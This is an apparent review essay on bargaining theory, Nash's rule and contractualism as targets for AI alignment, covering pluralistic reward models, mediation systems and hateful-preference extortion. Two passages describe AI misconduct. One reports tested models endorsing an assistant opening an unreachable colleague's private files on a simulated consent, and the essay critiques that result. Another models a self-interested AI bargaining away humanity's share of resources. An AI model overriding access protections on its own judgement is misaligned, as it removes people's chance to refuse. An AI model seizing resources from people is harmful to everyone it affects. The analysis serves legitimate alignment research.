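Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, examine three current methods of aligning AI: collecting moral judgements from the public, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it on a written list of principles. They argue that none of these gives people who dislike a controversial answer a good reason to accept it, whether as probably correct or as the result of a legitimate process. A fair bargain might make the process legitimate, though it wouldn't make the answer more likely to be correct.

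Some researchers would rather not align AI with a single target. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes work on pluralistic alignment, in which different stakeholders set their own targets. It also cites Henselmans and colleagues for the claim that fair alignment with many stakeholders is impossible in one system. Separate targets suit private matters such as fasting, on which two people can have assistants with opposite views. They don't help with criminal sentencing, or when one person's assistant affects someone else.

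### Why votes and averages can miss a compromise

Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, worries that an AI system could pursue the values of one part of society and ignore everyone else's views about safe and desirable behaviour. He considers two existing answers. The first is to align AI with the verdicts of a real or simulated moral parliament whose members represent the stakeholders' moral views. The second is to maximise socially expected choiceworthiness, which extends the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness from one undecided person to a whole society. A natural way to do this is to replace the person's credences with the share of people who hold each view.

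Lloyd argues that both proposals fail to select attractive available compromises, and he defends a bargaining-based target instead. For example, suppose 55 per cent of citizens want punishment to fit the crime and 45 per cent want it only to prevent reoffending. The sentencing system can recommend prison, treatment, or a short sentence combined with treatment. Each side values its favourite at 1, the other side's favourite at 0 and the combined sentence at 0.7. Having no agreed policy is worth 0 to both.

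| Rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Prison |
| Borda count | Prison |
| Socially expected choiceworthiness, equal stakes | Combined sentence |
| Socially expected choiceworthiness, stakes ten times as large on the second view | Treatment |
| Nash's rule, weighted by numbers of people | Combined sentence |

In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. For every 100 citizens, prison gets 110 points, the combined sentence 100 and treatment 90. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (Kuilman, Andriahamery and colleagues, 2023) tested this method as a way to maximise expected choiceworthiness across individuals, using the Moral Machine data on self-driving cars, and found that it seemed to work well on average. But a Borda count uses only rankings, so prison would still win even if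 both sides valued the combined sentence at 0.99.

Lloyd's complaint has less force against expected choiceworthiness, which selects the combined sentence when the stakes are equal. It fails to select that compromise if the majority is larger than 70 per cent or the stakes are very unequal, though its defenders would say that unequal stakes should count. Nash's rule can also give an awkward answer, because with a majority of 75 per cent it selects a lottery with a one in six chance of prison and a five in six chance of the combined sentence, and few people would want a court to draw lots.

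A parliament can also reach the compromise. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, which examines whether the evolutionary origins of our values should make us doubt them. The forum post *Automated Parliaments* describes how one might work. AI delegates for moral frameworks such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics debate a question and then vote, holding the same beliefs about their chances as the delegates in Bostrom's parliament. In the sentencing case, those beliefs would give both sides a reason to agree on the combined sentence. But as with Bostrom's parliament, somebody has to specify how the delegates bargain.

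### Agreement as an ideal with cheaper substitutes

An AI system can't gather everyone it affects each time it has to make a decision. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that it approximate an ideal, the agreement that rational parties would reach with full information and unlimited time. The system chooses among less demanding methods according to how accurate each is likely to be and how much time, money and computing it needs.

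The methods differ in how much of the bargaining actually takes place and in whether the parties settle one case or many. This table gives an example of each combination.

| | One case | How much each person's welfare counts | Rules for similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People bargain | Citizens' assembly on one policy | Public health body setting priorities | Legislature |
| The system models a bargain | Virtual bargaining | Implied valuation | Universalization |
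| The system reuses past results | Precedent | Stored welfare weights | Stored rules |

In virtual bargaining, the system simulates what the affected people would say to one another about the case. In implied valuation, it estimates how little weight an action would seem to give a person's welfare from that person's point of view. In universalization, it imagines what would happen if everyone followed a given rule. The theory began as an account of human moral psychology. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum call it a "triple theory" because it covers reasoning about agreements, consequences and rules.

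For example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every affected neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. A police officer who doesn't know this would enforce the ban. An AI system that had this information, and recognized that the ban is a substitute for such agreements, could allow an exception.

Nash's product enters as a measure of the ideal. Levine and colleagues multiply together everyone's gains over a "non-cooperative baseline", and suggest that the system choose the method with the highest value of

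expected Nash product of the result − cost of using the method

They present this formula as only one way to make the theory precise. The formula has a serious flaw, because the product depends on the units of utility but the cost doesn't. Suppose a simple rule would give two people gains of 2 each at no cost, and simulating a bargain would give them 3 each at a cost of 6. The net values are 4 and 3, so the system follows the rule. If we double the scale for one person's utility, the net values become 8 and 12, and the system simulates the bargain. Nash's rule still ranks the two results in the same order, but the formula's choice of method depends on an arbitrary unit.

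The number of people also affects the calculation. With ten people, the product is 1,024 if each gains 2 and 59,049 if each gains 3, so a penalty of 6 hardly matters. Taking logarithms would remove the dependence on units, because the system would then compare percentage changes in gains. But developers would have to decide how much computing a 1 per cent improvement is worth.

Another objection is that people don't always want bargaining. Guessing what everyone would accept is often considerate among friends, but in public life we usually expect others to follow known rules. It would be reckless for each driver on a busy road to work out a new compromise. Levine and colleagues can reply that rules are among their low-effort methods, and that the risk of serious harm from miscoordination is a reason to use them.

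The reply is weaker when a rule protects people from someone else's judgement about what is good for them. In one of their test cases, an AI agent must decide whether to open a password-protected file belonging to a research collaborator it can't contact. If the collaborator would have agreed, opening the file benefits everyone. But the password is there partly to stop others from making this decision for the collaborator, and a simulated "yes" gives them no chance to refuse.

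### Mutual advantage and reasonable rejection

Levine and colleagues define a contract as an agreement that self-interested parties enter freely because each expects to do better than with their best outside option. They add that nobody may deceive, manipulate or coerce anyone else. This is the mutual-advantage form of contractualism that David Gauthier defended, in which morality consists of terms that each of us benefits from accepting.

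T. M. Scanlon's version, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds instead that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon's parties want to justify themselves to one another, so a person's objection counts because of the reasons behind it, even if that person could do nothing about being ignored.

Nash's rule models mutual advantage, since a party with a better fallback gets better terms. Gauthier used a different formula, but it also measures what people gain from cooperating. For two parties, it gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

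The two kinds of contractualism can disagree about the same deal. If a rich person and a poor person with only £1 divide £100, Nash's rule gives the poor person about £23. Both gain, so the deal passes the test of mutual advantage, but the poor person could reasonably reject a principle that pays people less because they are poorer. Similarly, an AI company that offered medical advice to a town without doctors, in exchange for everyone's private messages, might get an agreement that benefits both sides but that the residents could reasonably reject.

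Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal could instead be what nobody can reasonably reject, and they think much of their framework would survive. But the Nash product might not, because replacing the self-interested bargain with impartial deliberation means we have to say how impartial people would choose. Someone who thought they had an equal chance of being any of the parties, and wanted the highest expected utility, would maximise the sum of utilities. Others would give priority to whoever has the strongest complaint. Either approach requires comparing what is at stake for different people, which Nash's rule doesn't require.

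*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the use of preferences. It proposes that all the stakeholders instead agree on standards for a system's social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the system be aligned with those standards. A patient and an insurer might agree that a medical assistant should be honest without agreeing on how much any treatment is worth.

### What counts as no agreement about AI

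A bargain over advanced AI has no obvious disagreement point. Suppose a leading group and everyone else could share 100 units of benefits from a new system, measured relative to having no AI. Each side values its share in proportion to its size, and the two sides have equal weights.

| If there is no agreement | Utilities for leading group and everyone else | Division under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
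| There is no AI at all | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Today's systems stay, but nobody builds the new one | 20 and 10 | 55 and 45 |
| Both sides race to build it | 25 and 5 | 60 and 40 |
| The leading group builds it alone | 70 and 10 | 80 and 20 |
| Everyone dies | −900 and −1,000 | 100 and 0 |

The figures are invented, but they show how much the choice of baseline could matter. If the disagreement point is everyone's death, a side that minds extinction only 10 per cent less than the other gets all the benefits. That baseline also removes most of the protection a disagreement point normally provides, because anyone whose life is worth living counts as having gained from the deal, however badly the system treats them.

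If the bargain starts from a world without AI, nobody can end up worse off because of AI, but Nash's rule may have nothing to select because some people object to AI on principle. Suppose one person thinks a powerful system must never perform a certain act, and another thinks it would be monstrous for the system not to. If each would rather have no AI than an AI that gets this wrong, no system improves on the baseline for both. With billions of people, there would almost certainly be such a pair.

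We could exclude objections of this kind, or use a baseline less favourable to the objectors so that they gain from a compromise. Either change would make an agreement possible by weakening somebody's veto, so the developers would need to defend the change to the people who had wanted to use that veto.

### Hateful preferences

Counting everyone's preferences equally means including people who want others to suffer. The forum discussion around *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* concerns coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. One version uses a parliament of delegates, with a random dictator as the negotiating baseline. A commenter, agreeing with an objection from a writer named Cederborg, argues that if 1 per cent of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell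 is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, that 1 per cent could take the entire future.

To see why, suppose everyone else assigns a utility of 1 to heaven, 0 to a future in which the hateful group controls all the resources but hurts nobody, and −100 to hell. A random dictator gives them heaven with probability 0.99 and hell with probability 0.01, for an expected utility of −0.01, so they would prefer to let the hateful group control all the resources.

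Nash's rule doesn't necessarily select what people would accept in desperation. Suppose the hateful group values hell at 1, controlling all the resources at 0.5, and heaven for everyone at 0. If the exponents match the groups' sizes, the rule gives these results.

| Badness of hell, as a multiple of heaven's goodness | Most the others would give up | What Nash's rule gives the hateful group |
|---|---|---|
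| 10 | 11% of the resources | 2% |
| 100 | Everything | 3% |
| 1,000 | Everything | 12% |
| 10,000 | Everything | Everything |

The weighted rule therefore resists this kind of extortion up to a point, then fails completely. It fails for the same reason that the insect theory won in the dam example: the other side has far more to lose without an agreement.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests fixing the problem by filtering preferences according to what they are about. A preference about a man named Steve would count only if it shows concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. If this filter removes the wish for hell, the hateful group's best outcome becomes controlling the resources. The random draw then gives the group an expected 1 per cent of them, and it no longer has a means of extortion.

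The filter also affects less extreme people. Many crime victims want the offender punished because he deserves it. That wish wouldn't count, because it shows no concern for the offender's well-being and he probably wouldn't approve of it. But a religious persecutor might sincerely want to harm people's bodies to save their souls. Somebody would have to decide whether that is concern for their well-being, and the persecutor and his victims would disagree.

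Another idea from forum discussions is to bargain twice. In the first bargain, people's preferences about how other people's lives go have no effect, and in the second they count fully, with the first result as the disagreement point. Hateful people could then get what they want only in exchange for something that makes their victims better off than the first bargain did. This protects people without anyone having to sort good motives from bad. But the first bargain also excludes love and concern for others, so a person whom many people care about gets no benefit from that until the second.

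*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* goes further and argues that the mistake is building any AI that does what a group wants. On this view, hateful majorities and hateful minorities are special cases of the same problem, and a better voting or bargaining rule won't solve it. Rights that no bargain can override would answer part of the objection, but the alignment target would then be a set of rights plus a bargain within the limits they set, and the bargain could not determine what those rights should be.

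### Deep democracy and people without power

Supporters of "deep democracy", a term from online debates about good futures with AI, want advanced AI to pursue some combination of everyone's interests. Nash's rule is a natural candidate because it gives small minorities some of what they want, even when a majority vote would give them nothing.

One reply in the forum debate is that nobody may ever get to choose such a target. An AI company might build more and better models for its customers, obey the law and add some restrictions to protect its reputation, without its executives ever deciding which moral views their systems should serve. A supporter can answer that these commercial decisions still determine whose interests count, and that a bargain provides a standard for criticising them.

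It is harder to explain why people with power would agree. Suppose the leading group in the earlier table contains 5 per cent of the population, and we use numbers of people as exponents. If the disagreement point is no AI at all, the group gets 5 of the 100 units, and it has no reason to sign because it could get 70 by building the system alone. If the disagreement point is instead what would happen without the group's consent, it gets 71, compared with 80 if the two sides have equal weights. Counting every person equally makes little difference once the disagreement point reflects who has power.

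The best time for an equal bargain is before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose two rival groups each have an even chance of winning a race and keeping all the benefits, and each group's utility is the square root of its share. Racing gives each group an expected utility of 0.5, while an equal division gives each about 0.71. Each would accept as little as a quarter of the benefits to avoid racing. A group confident of winning would refuse an equal division.

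Beings that can't bargain at all are in a worse position. Levine and colleagues' definition of a contract by mutual benefit doesn't obviously include animals, and a deal among states and companies could allow a lot of animal suffering. Making animals parties to the bargain brings back the problems of numbers and utilities described earlier.

AI systems could also have claims, and they raise a problem that animals don't, because people can copy them. If 8 billion people shared resources with 80 billion AI copies, and every person and copy had an equal exponent, people would get about 9 per cent of the resources. Whoever could afford the most computers could then buy the largest share by running the most copies.

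### When the AI is one of the bargainers

So far the AI has only carried out a bargain among people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what would happen if AI systems pursued their own goals and bargained with humanity. He tests the hope that people and AI will always need each other, so the relationship will stay good for both.

In his model, the two sides divide one unit of resources. The AI produces at full capacity only if people get enough to maintain their labour and institutions. People's disagreement point, which is what they have if bargaining fails, can be lower than their position before AI existed, for example because the AI outbids them for land and energy. The agreement maximises a weighted Nash product, where the AI's weight represents advantages such as patience and speed.

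Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, and people need a tenth of the resources to keep working. Suppose also that the AI doesn't care about people but would produce half as much without them. If the two sides failed to agree, people would have half the utility they had before AI. On Mohseni's formula, their utility was 0.63 before AI and would be 0.32 without an agreement.

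| AI's weight in the bargain | People's share of resources | People's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 11% | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.33 |

As the AI's weight approaches 1, its share approaches the most that people will accept, which here leaves them with only the tenth they need to keep working. Every agreement in the table is peaceful and efficient, and both sides prefer it to no deal. In all but the first row, people are worse off than if AI had never existed.

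Giving people more weight in the bargain can't help once the AI hardly needs them. The AI will give up at most the fraction of its output that depends on people, and in this example people need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. If the AI could produce more than three quarters of its full output alone, it would accept no deal that gave them that much, unless they could inflict large losses on it.

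People would then depend on the AI caring about them. If α is the weight the AI gives to people's utility and κ is what it could produce for its own goals with all the resources, leaving people a quarter of them costs it 0.25κ. An AI that no longer needs people will do this only if

α × 0.63 ≥ (1 − α) × 0.25κ

α must be at least 0.28 when κ is 1, 0.80 when κ is 10, and about 0.98 when κ is 100. As Mohseni points out, these values depend on the units of utility. But in any units, the requirement approaches complete alignment if the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than people's. Far less alignment is necessary if the AI has goals it can satisfy with few resources, or if AI makes people's own resources productive enough. People could also keep their old position if an AI that didn't need them left them alone.

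Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will need people less and have more bargaining power. His model works out what follows from these assumptions but doesn't show that they are true. He also notes that Nash's axioms don't single out the Nash solution here, because the AI's output jumps when people get enough to keep working, so the feasible set may not be convex. He therefore adopts the Nash product as a modelling choice. The claim that a self-interested AI won't give people more than their cooperation is worth doesn't depend on that choice.

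The model also applies if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own. The second party is then whoever controls the AI, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. People who control something that AI needs, such as chips, would be protected, but others would be protected only if that group chose to share the benefits.

Mohseni recommends building ways to commit AI to future terms while people can still halt its development, because terms negotiated later will reflect the AI's greater power. The same reasoning applies to a bargain among people. A leading group has more reason to accept equal weights while it still needs other countries' chips, workers or permission than it will have once it can build the system alone.

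## Putting bargaining into AI training and decisions

Researchers have tried applying Nash's rule when training a model, having an AI system simulate a bargain before it acts, and having a mediator use the rule to propose terms to people. The results below come from simulations, written test cases and records of past negotiations, not from products in use.

### One reward model per group

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts these choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks response A over response B with probability

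1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward. A response that scores 1 point higher than another wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95 per cent.

The usual method fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes fitting a separate reward model for each party instead, then training a single model to maximise the product of the parties' gains. A party can be a person or a group, as long as the data record which party made each comparison.

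Suppose writers use an AI assistant for comments on their drafts. Half of them (group 1) want blunt criticism and the other half (group 2) want encouragement. The existing model gives vague comments that neither group likes. We use this model as the disagreement point.

| Response | Reward for groups 1 and 2 | Average reward | Gain for groups 1 and 2 | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 7 and 2 | 4.5 | 6 and 0 | 0 |
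| Frank but kind | 4 and 4 | 4 | 3 and 2 | 6 |
| Encouraging | 1 and 5 | 3 | 0 and 3 | 0 |
| Vague (existing model) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Averaging the rewards selects the blunt response, which gives group 2 nothing. Nash's rule selects the frank but kind one, and no random mixture of responses has a larger product.

Scale invariance is useful here. If we multiply group 2's rewards by 4, the encouraging response has the highest average, but Nash's rule still selects the frank but kind one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, larger rewards mean that a group's raters choose more consistently, perhaps because they feel strongly or because they are more careful. Averaging gives the group more influence in either case.

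Zhong and colleagues use a simpler example to show how a single reward model can fail. Half the population prefers A to C and C to B, the other half prefers B to C and C to A, and both halves like C almost as much as their favourite. If people always pick the option they like better, each option wins exactly half of its comparisons in the pooled data. A single reward model then scores all three equally and fails to favour C, the compromise.

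This example overstates the problem, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose less consistently between options they value similarly. If each half's rewards are 1 for its favourite, 0.9 for C and 0 for the other option, C wins about 59 per cent of the pooled comparisons against either A or B. A single reward model would therefore rank C, the compromise, highest. Pooling is more harmful when one group is larger, supplies more data or chooses more consistently.

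### What pessimism guards against

Zhong and colleagues call their method pessimistic because it judges each policy, or way of responding to prompts, by the worst rewards still plausible given the data. They first estimate all the parties' rewards together, assuming that everyone cares about the same few features of a response but weights them differently. This lets them use one party's comparisons to help estimate another's rewards. They then calculate a range of plausible rewards for each party and choose the policy whose Nash product is largest when every party's rewards take the least favourable values in these ranges.

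For example, suppose the writing assistant could also send a numbered list of faults. The list's estimated gains are 3.5 and 2.5, so their product is 8.75, compared with 6 for the frank but kind response. But raters have seen only a few of these lists, so each gain could be 1.5 lower, making the worst plausible product 2 × 1 = 2. Raters have seen many frank but kind responses, so those gains could be at most 0.2 lower, and the worst plausible product is about 5. The pessimistic method therefore selects the frank but kind response. Without this precaution, training would tend to find responses whose gains are overestimated.

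Reward errors matter most for a party that gains little. An error of 0.5 changes a gain of 6 by about 8 per cent, but it can double a gain of 0.5 or reduce it to zero, which makes the whole product zero.

Zhong and colleagues prove that the trained policy approaches the best one as the data grow. Their bound on the shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per party, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. The bound also depends on the party whose data are least informative about the best policy's responses. Collecting more data from a group that is already well represented therefore does little to tighten the bound.

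Pessimism doesn't correct for raters who misreport or for people who weren't asked. The guarantee also compares the result only with policies that always give the same response to the same prompt, so it leaves out the lotteries that Nash's theorem relies on.

In a simulation, Zhong and colleagues gave 24 artificial parties nine possible responses to each of three prompts. The parties formed three clusters with different preferences. The new method came closer to the best Nash result than estimating each party's rewards separately, and outperformed fitting one reward model to all the comparisons.

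This supports keeping the groups' data separate, but it isn't evidence that multiplying gains is better than adding them. The new method also beat the pooled model on average reward and on the reward of the worst-off party. Zhong and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for policies that maximise either of those, so choosing among the three objectives is a moral decision.

Some groups have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no reward function can represent. For these cases, Zhong and colleagues drop the Nash product and instead average the parties' preferences between each pair of responses.

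### Finding a zero

People's comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. If we added 100 to all of group 2's rewards, the formula would predict the same choices, so we can't use the data to determine the baseline for measuring gains.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues measure each party's gains relative to its least favourite response to the prompt, and mention the reward from a reference policy as an alternative baseline. In a later revision, they instead add one constant to every party's rewards, large enough to make all the rewards positive. They acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies.

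The table shows the Nash products for the writing assistant if we add a constant to each gain.

| Constant | Blunt | Frank but kind | Encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 160 | 156 | 130 |

With a constant of 10, the product selects the blunt response, as averaging did. A shared constant also removes scale invariance. With a constant of 1, dividing group 2's gains by 10 would make the blunt response win by 7 to 4.8.

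Using the least favourite response can cause the same problem, because a language model can produce almost any text. If the worst possible response is an insult that both groups rate 10 points below the existing model, measuring gains from the insult gives the products in the last row.

The existing model is a better baseline, since it is what people will have if the developers change nothing. But it may favour one group. If the assistant already gave blunt comments, every other response would leave group 1 worse off, and Nash's rule would keep the assistant as it is. Developers then have to decide whether group 1 is entitled to that advantage.

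The two versions of the paper also handle trades between prompts differently. Suppose group 1 cares mostly about comments on essays and group 2 about comments on poems. Each group gains 10 from its favourite response on its own subject and 1 from its favourite response on the other subject. It gains nothing from the other group's favourite, and no compromise response exists.

The 2024 version multiplies the groups' gains for each prompt and then averages the products, which are all zero here. The revision first averages each group's gains over all the prompts and then multiplies the averages. It can therefore give group 1 its favourite for essays and group 2 its favourite for poems, so that each group gains 5 on average. Settling the prompts together makes this trade possible, as it did with Jenny's two decisions.

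### Groups that misreport

In their August 2026 survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues class Zhong and colleagues' method among those that combine the groups' utilities with a formula. They say that such methods improve fairness and reduce domination by one group, but that the results depend strongly on the formula. They also describe research that treats the groups as players in a game who may misreport their preferences to influence the model, including work by Sun and colleagues and by Hao and Duan on truthful reporting and on how to weight the groups.

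A group may need to misreport only slightly to benefit, as the writing assistant example shows. Suppose the assistant can vary its responses, and group 1's raters pretend to gain 2.25 from the frank but kind response instead of 3. They would choose it over the encouraging response about 90 per cent of the time instead of 95, and choose the blunt response over it about 98 per cent of the time instead of 95. Nash's rule would then give blunt comments 20 per cent of the time, raising group 1's true gain from 3 to 3.6 and lowering group 2's from 2 to 1.6.

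Developers would struggle to detect this, because honest raters who liked the compromise slightly less would produce the same data, and so could ordinary sampling error.

Much of the research that Cai and colleagues survey uses Nash's name for an idea other than bargaining. Nash learning from human feedback, for example, looks for a Nash equilibrium between two competing policies. In its basic form, the equilibrium is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. If 60 per cent of the writers wanted blunt comments and everyone always picked the response they liked better, the blunt response would beat each alternative 60 to 40. The equilibrium policy would therefore give blunt comments every time, and the minority would have none of the protection that a bargain provides.

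### Simulating a bargain before acting

Training sets a model's general behaviour, but an AI agent may still face a case where following a rule seems to make everyone worse off. Levine and colleagues proposed approximating the agreement that rational parties would reach, and tested whether prompts could make models reason this way. They used four models from 2025: DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

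The main test had 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule, such as a ban on searching a colleague's private files. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would bring a small benefit, mostly to one person, and might do serious harm. In the 120 hard cases, it would do little harm and benefit everyone, including the person whom the rule protects. Levine and colleagues counted following the rule as correct in every easy case and breaking it as correct in every hard case.

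The bargaining prompt has the model list everyone involved and the possible actions, then simulate a negotiation among the parties, imagining that they are all present and fully informed and have unlimited time. Another prompt has the model first choose between rules and bargaining, and bargain only if the situation is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate. Levine and colleagues measured computational effort by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the model's output.

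| Prompt | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | Nearly perfect | Fairly good | Very low |
| Apply the obvious rules | Nearly perfect | Low | Low |
| Simulate a bargain | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Highest |
| Choose between rules and bargaining | Nearly perfect | Generally high | Between the two |

In one hard case, a project will fail unless an AI assistant retrieves a work email from the private archive of Chloe, a team member who can't be reached. Success would bring the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and secure everyone's jobs, including hers. DeepSeek R1 opposed retrieving the email when it gave a simple answer or applied rules, but supported it when it simulated a bargain. It reasoned that Chloe would probably consent because the intrusion was small and she wanted the project to succeed.

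Levine and colleagues conclude that prompts can make models trade effort against accuracy, and call the experiment an initial illustration. The smallest model, o4-mini, seemed to benefit most from choosing a method first. They say future tests should cover a wider range of moral trade-offs and check whether the accuracy gains come from the extra computing.

The bargaining prompt's high accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers according to what would benefit everyone, and the prompt instructs the model to maximise mutual benefit and ignore other moral ideas. The test therefore measures how well a model applies their standard, not whether the standard is right. The rules prompt was bound to do badly on the hard cases, because the correct answer in those cases is always to break the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, also helped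 to write the stories.

The experiment also does not test Nash's rule in particular. The prompts never mention the product of gains, and a model that added up benefits and harms would give the same answers. A better test would include cases where the action with the largest total is not the one with the largest product.

Simulated agreement may also leave out the terms that would make people agree. In the stories used to develop the prompts, a stranger offers Hank money to do something to his absent neighbour's property. In one, he would get $1 million for replacing a flower in the neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. The correct answer is yes, because the neighbour would supposedly agree. But a real neighbour would probably ask for a share of the money. If both men valued money in proportion to its amount and the flower was worth almost nothing, Nash's rule would give them about half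 each. The model only has to answer yes or no, and nothing in the story requires Hank to share the money.

The bargaining prompt removes another likely objection by telling the model to assume that its decision won't necessarily set a precedent. Chloe might not mind an assistant reading one harmless email but still refuse, because she doesn't want assistants to open her archive whenever they think she would agree. The assistant also simulates Chloe's side of the negotiation while working for the project's director, who is on the other side. To find out whether such simulations represent real people's views accurately, researchers would have to compare them with what people like Chloe say when asked.

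### Proposing terms to the parties

If the parties can speak for themselves, an AI system could act as a mediator. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) train a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, to propose how much utility each of two parties should get. The model learns from past agreements, so without guidance it would copy the inefficient deals that people often make.

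To prevent this, Singh and colleagues correct its output during the last steps. Each correction moves the two utilities towards a larger Nash product and penalises any result that gives a party less than its disagreement utility. The system needs both disagreement utilities and some of the parties' priorities as input. The mediator in Gupta and colleagues' impossibility result has less information, since it sees only the direction in which each party wants to move.

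Singh and colleagues trained the system on artificial bargains and two collections of real negotiations, CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal, and kept some cases of each kind for testing. In CaSiNo, people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. In Deal or No Deal, they divided books, hats and balls. The scores are the average Nash product as a percentage of the best possible one.

| Negotiations | Without guidance | With guidance |
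|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 24% | 99% |
| CaSiNo | 6% | 54% |
| Deal or No Deal | 67% | 89% |

With guidance, neither party ever ended up below its disagreement utility. When Singh and colleagues applied the corrections at every step, the score on the artificial bargains fell to 59 per cent.

The scores for the real negotiations are hard to interpret because the system treats the Pareto frontier as a quarter circle. If each person's utility runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, and the disagreement point is zero, the best point on that curve gives each person about 0.71, for a product of 0.5. The reported results for the guided system imply a best product of 0.5 in both collections. This suggests that Singh and colleagues measured success against the assumed curve rather than the deals the negotiators could have made.

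Two campers who value the items the same way can't both get 0.71, because their utilities always add up to 1. At best they can get 0.5 each, which would score 50 per cent. An even split of every item would score 50 per cent whatever the campers' priorities, almost as much as the guided system's 54 per cent. Singh and colleagues also chose the system's settings by trying many combinations on the test data, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new cases.

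Even with an accurate pair of utilities, somebody still has to find a division of the items that produces those utilities. The people in the two collections negotiated only with each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would accept the system's proposals.

Bargaining could also help settle how an AI system treats different groups. *Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) proposes that stakeholders negotiate a "fairness debt contract" with three terms that designers now usually set alone: a fairness threshold (such as how large a disparity between groups to allow), a weight for harms, and a limit on how much accuracy to give up.

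The proposed median-then-Nash procedure uses medians to narrow the terms, then applies Nash bargaining. In a simulation with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds, it reached agreement in every round, while a procedure that required unanimity never did. Median-then-Nash scored 4.06 for welfare, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone.

Welfare here means the sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction with the terms, not what later happens to the people the system affects. Nash's rule doesn't aim to maximize this sum, but the median threshold does maximize it if each stakeholder's satisfaction falls in proportion to the distance between the chosen threshold and the one they want.

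Suppose five stakeholders want disparity limits of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 14 per cent. Each one's satisfaction is 12 minus the number of percentage points between the chosen limit and their preferred one, and having no contract is worth 0. The median, 3 per cent, gives a total satisfaction of 46 but leaves the last stakeholder with only 1. Nash's rule selects about 4.5 per cent, which lowers the total to about 43 and raises the last stakeholder's satisfaction to about 2.5. Which limit is better depends on how much protection someone with an unusual view should get.

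The median is harder to manipulate, which matters more with real organisations than with simulated ones. The last stakeholder can't move it by asking for 15 per cent instead of 14. Under Nash's rule, the same exaggeration would raise the limit from about 4.5 to about 5.3 per cent. Under median-then-Nash, stakeholders could still gain by exaggerating about whatever the medians don't settle.
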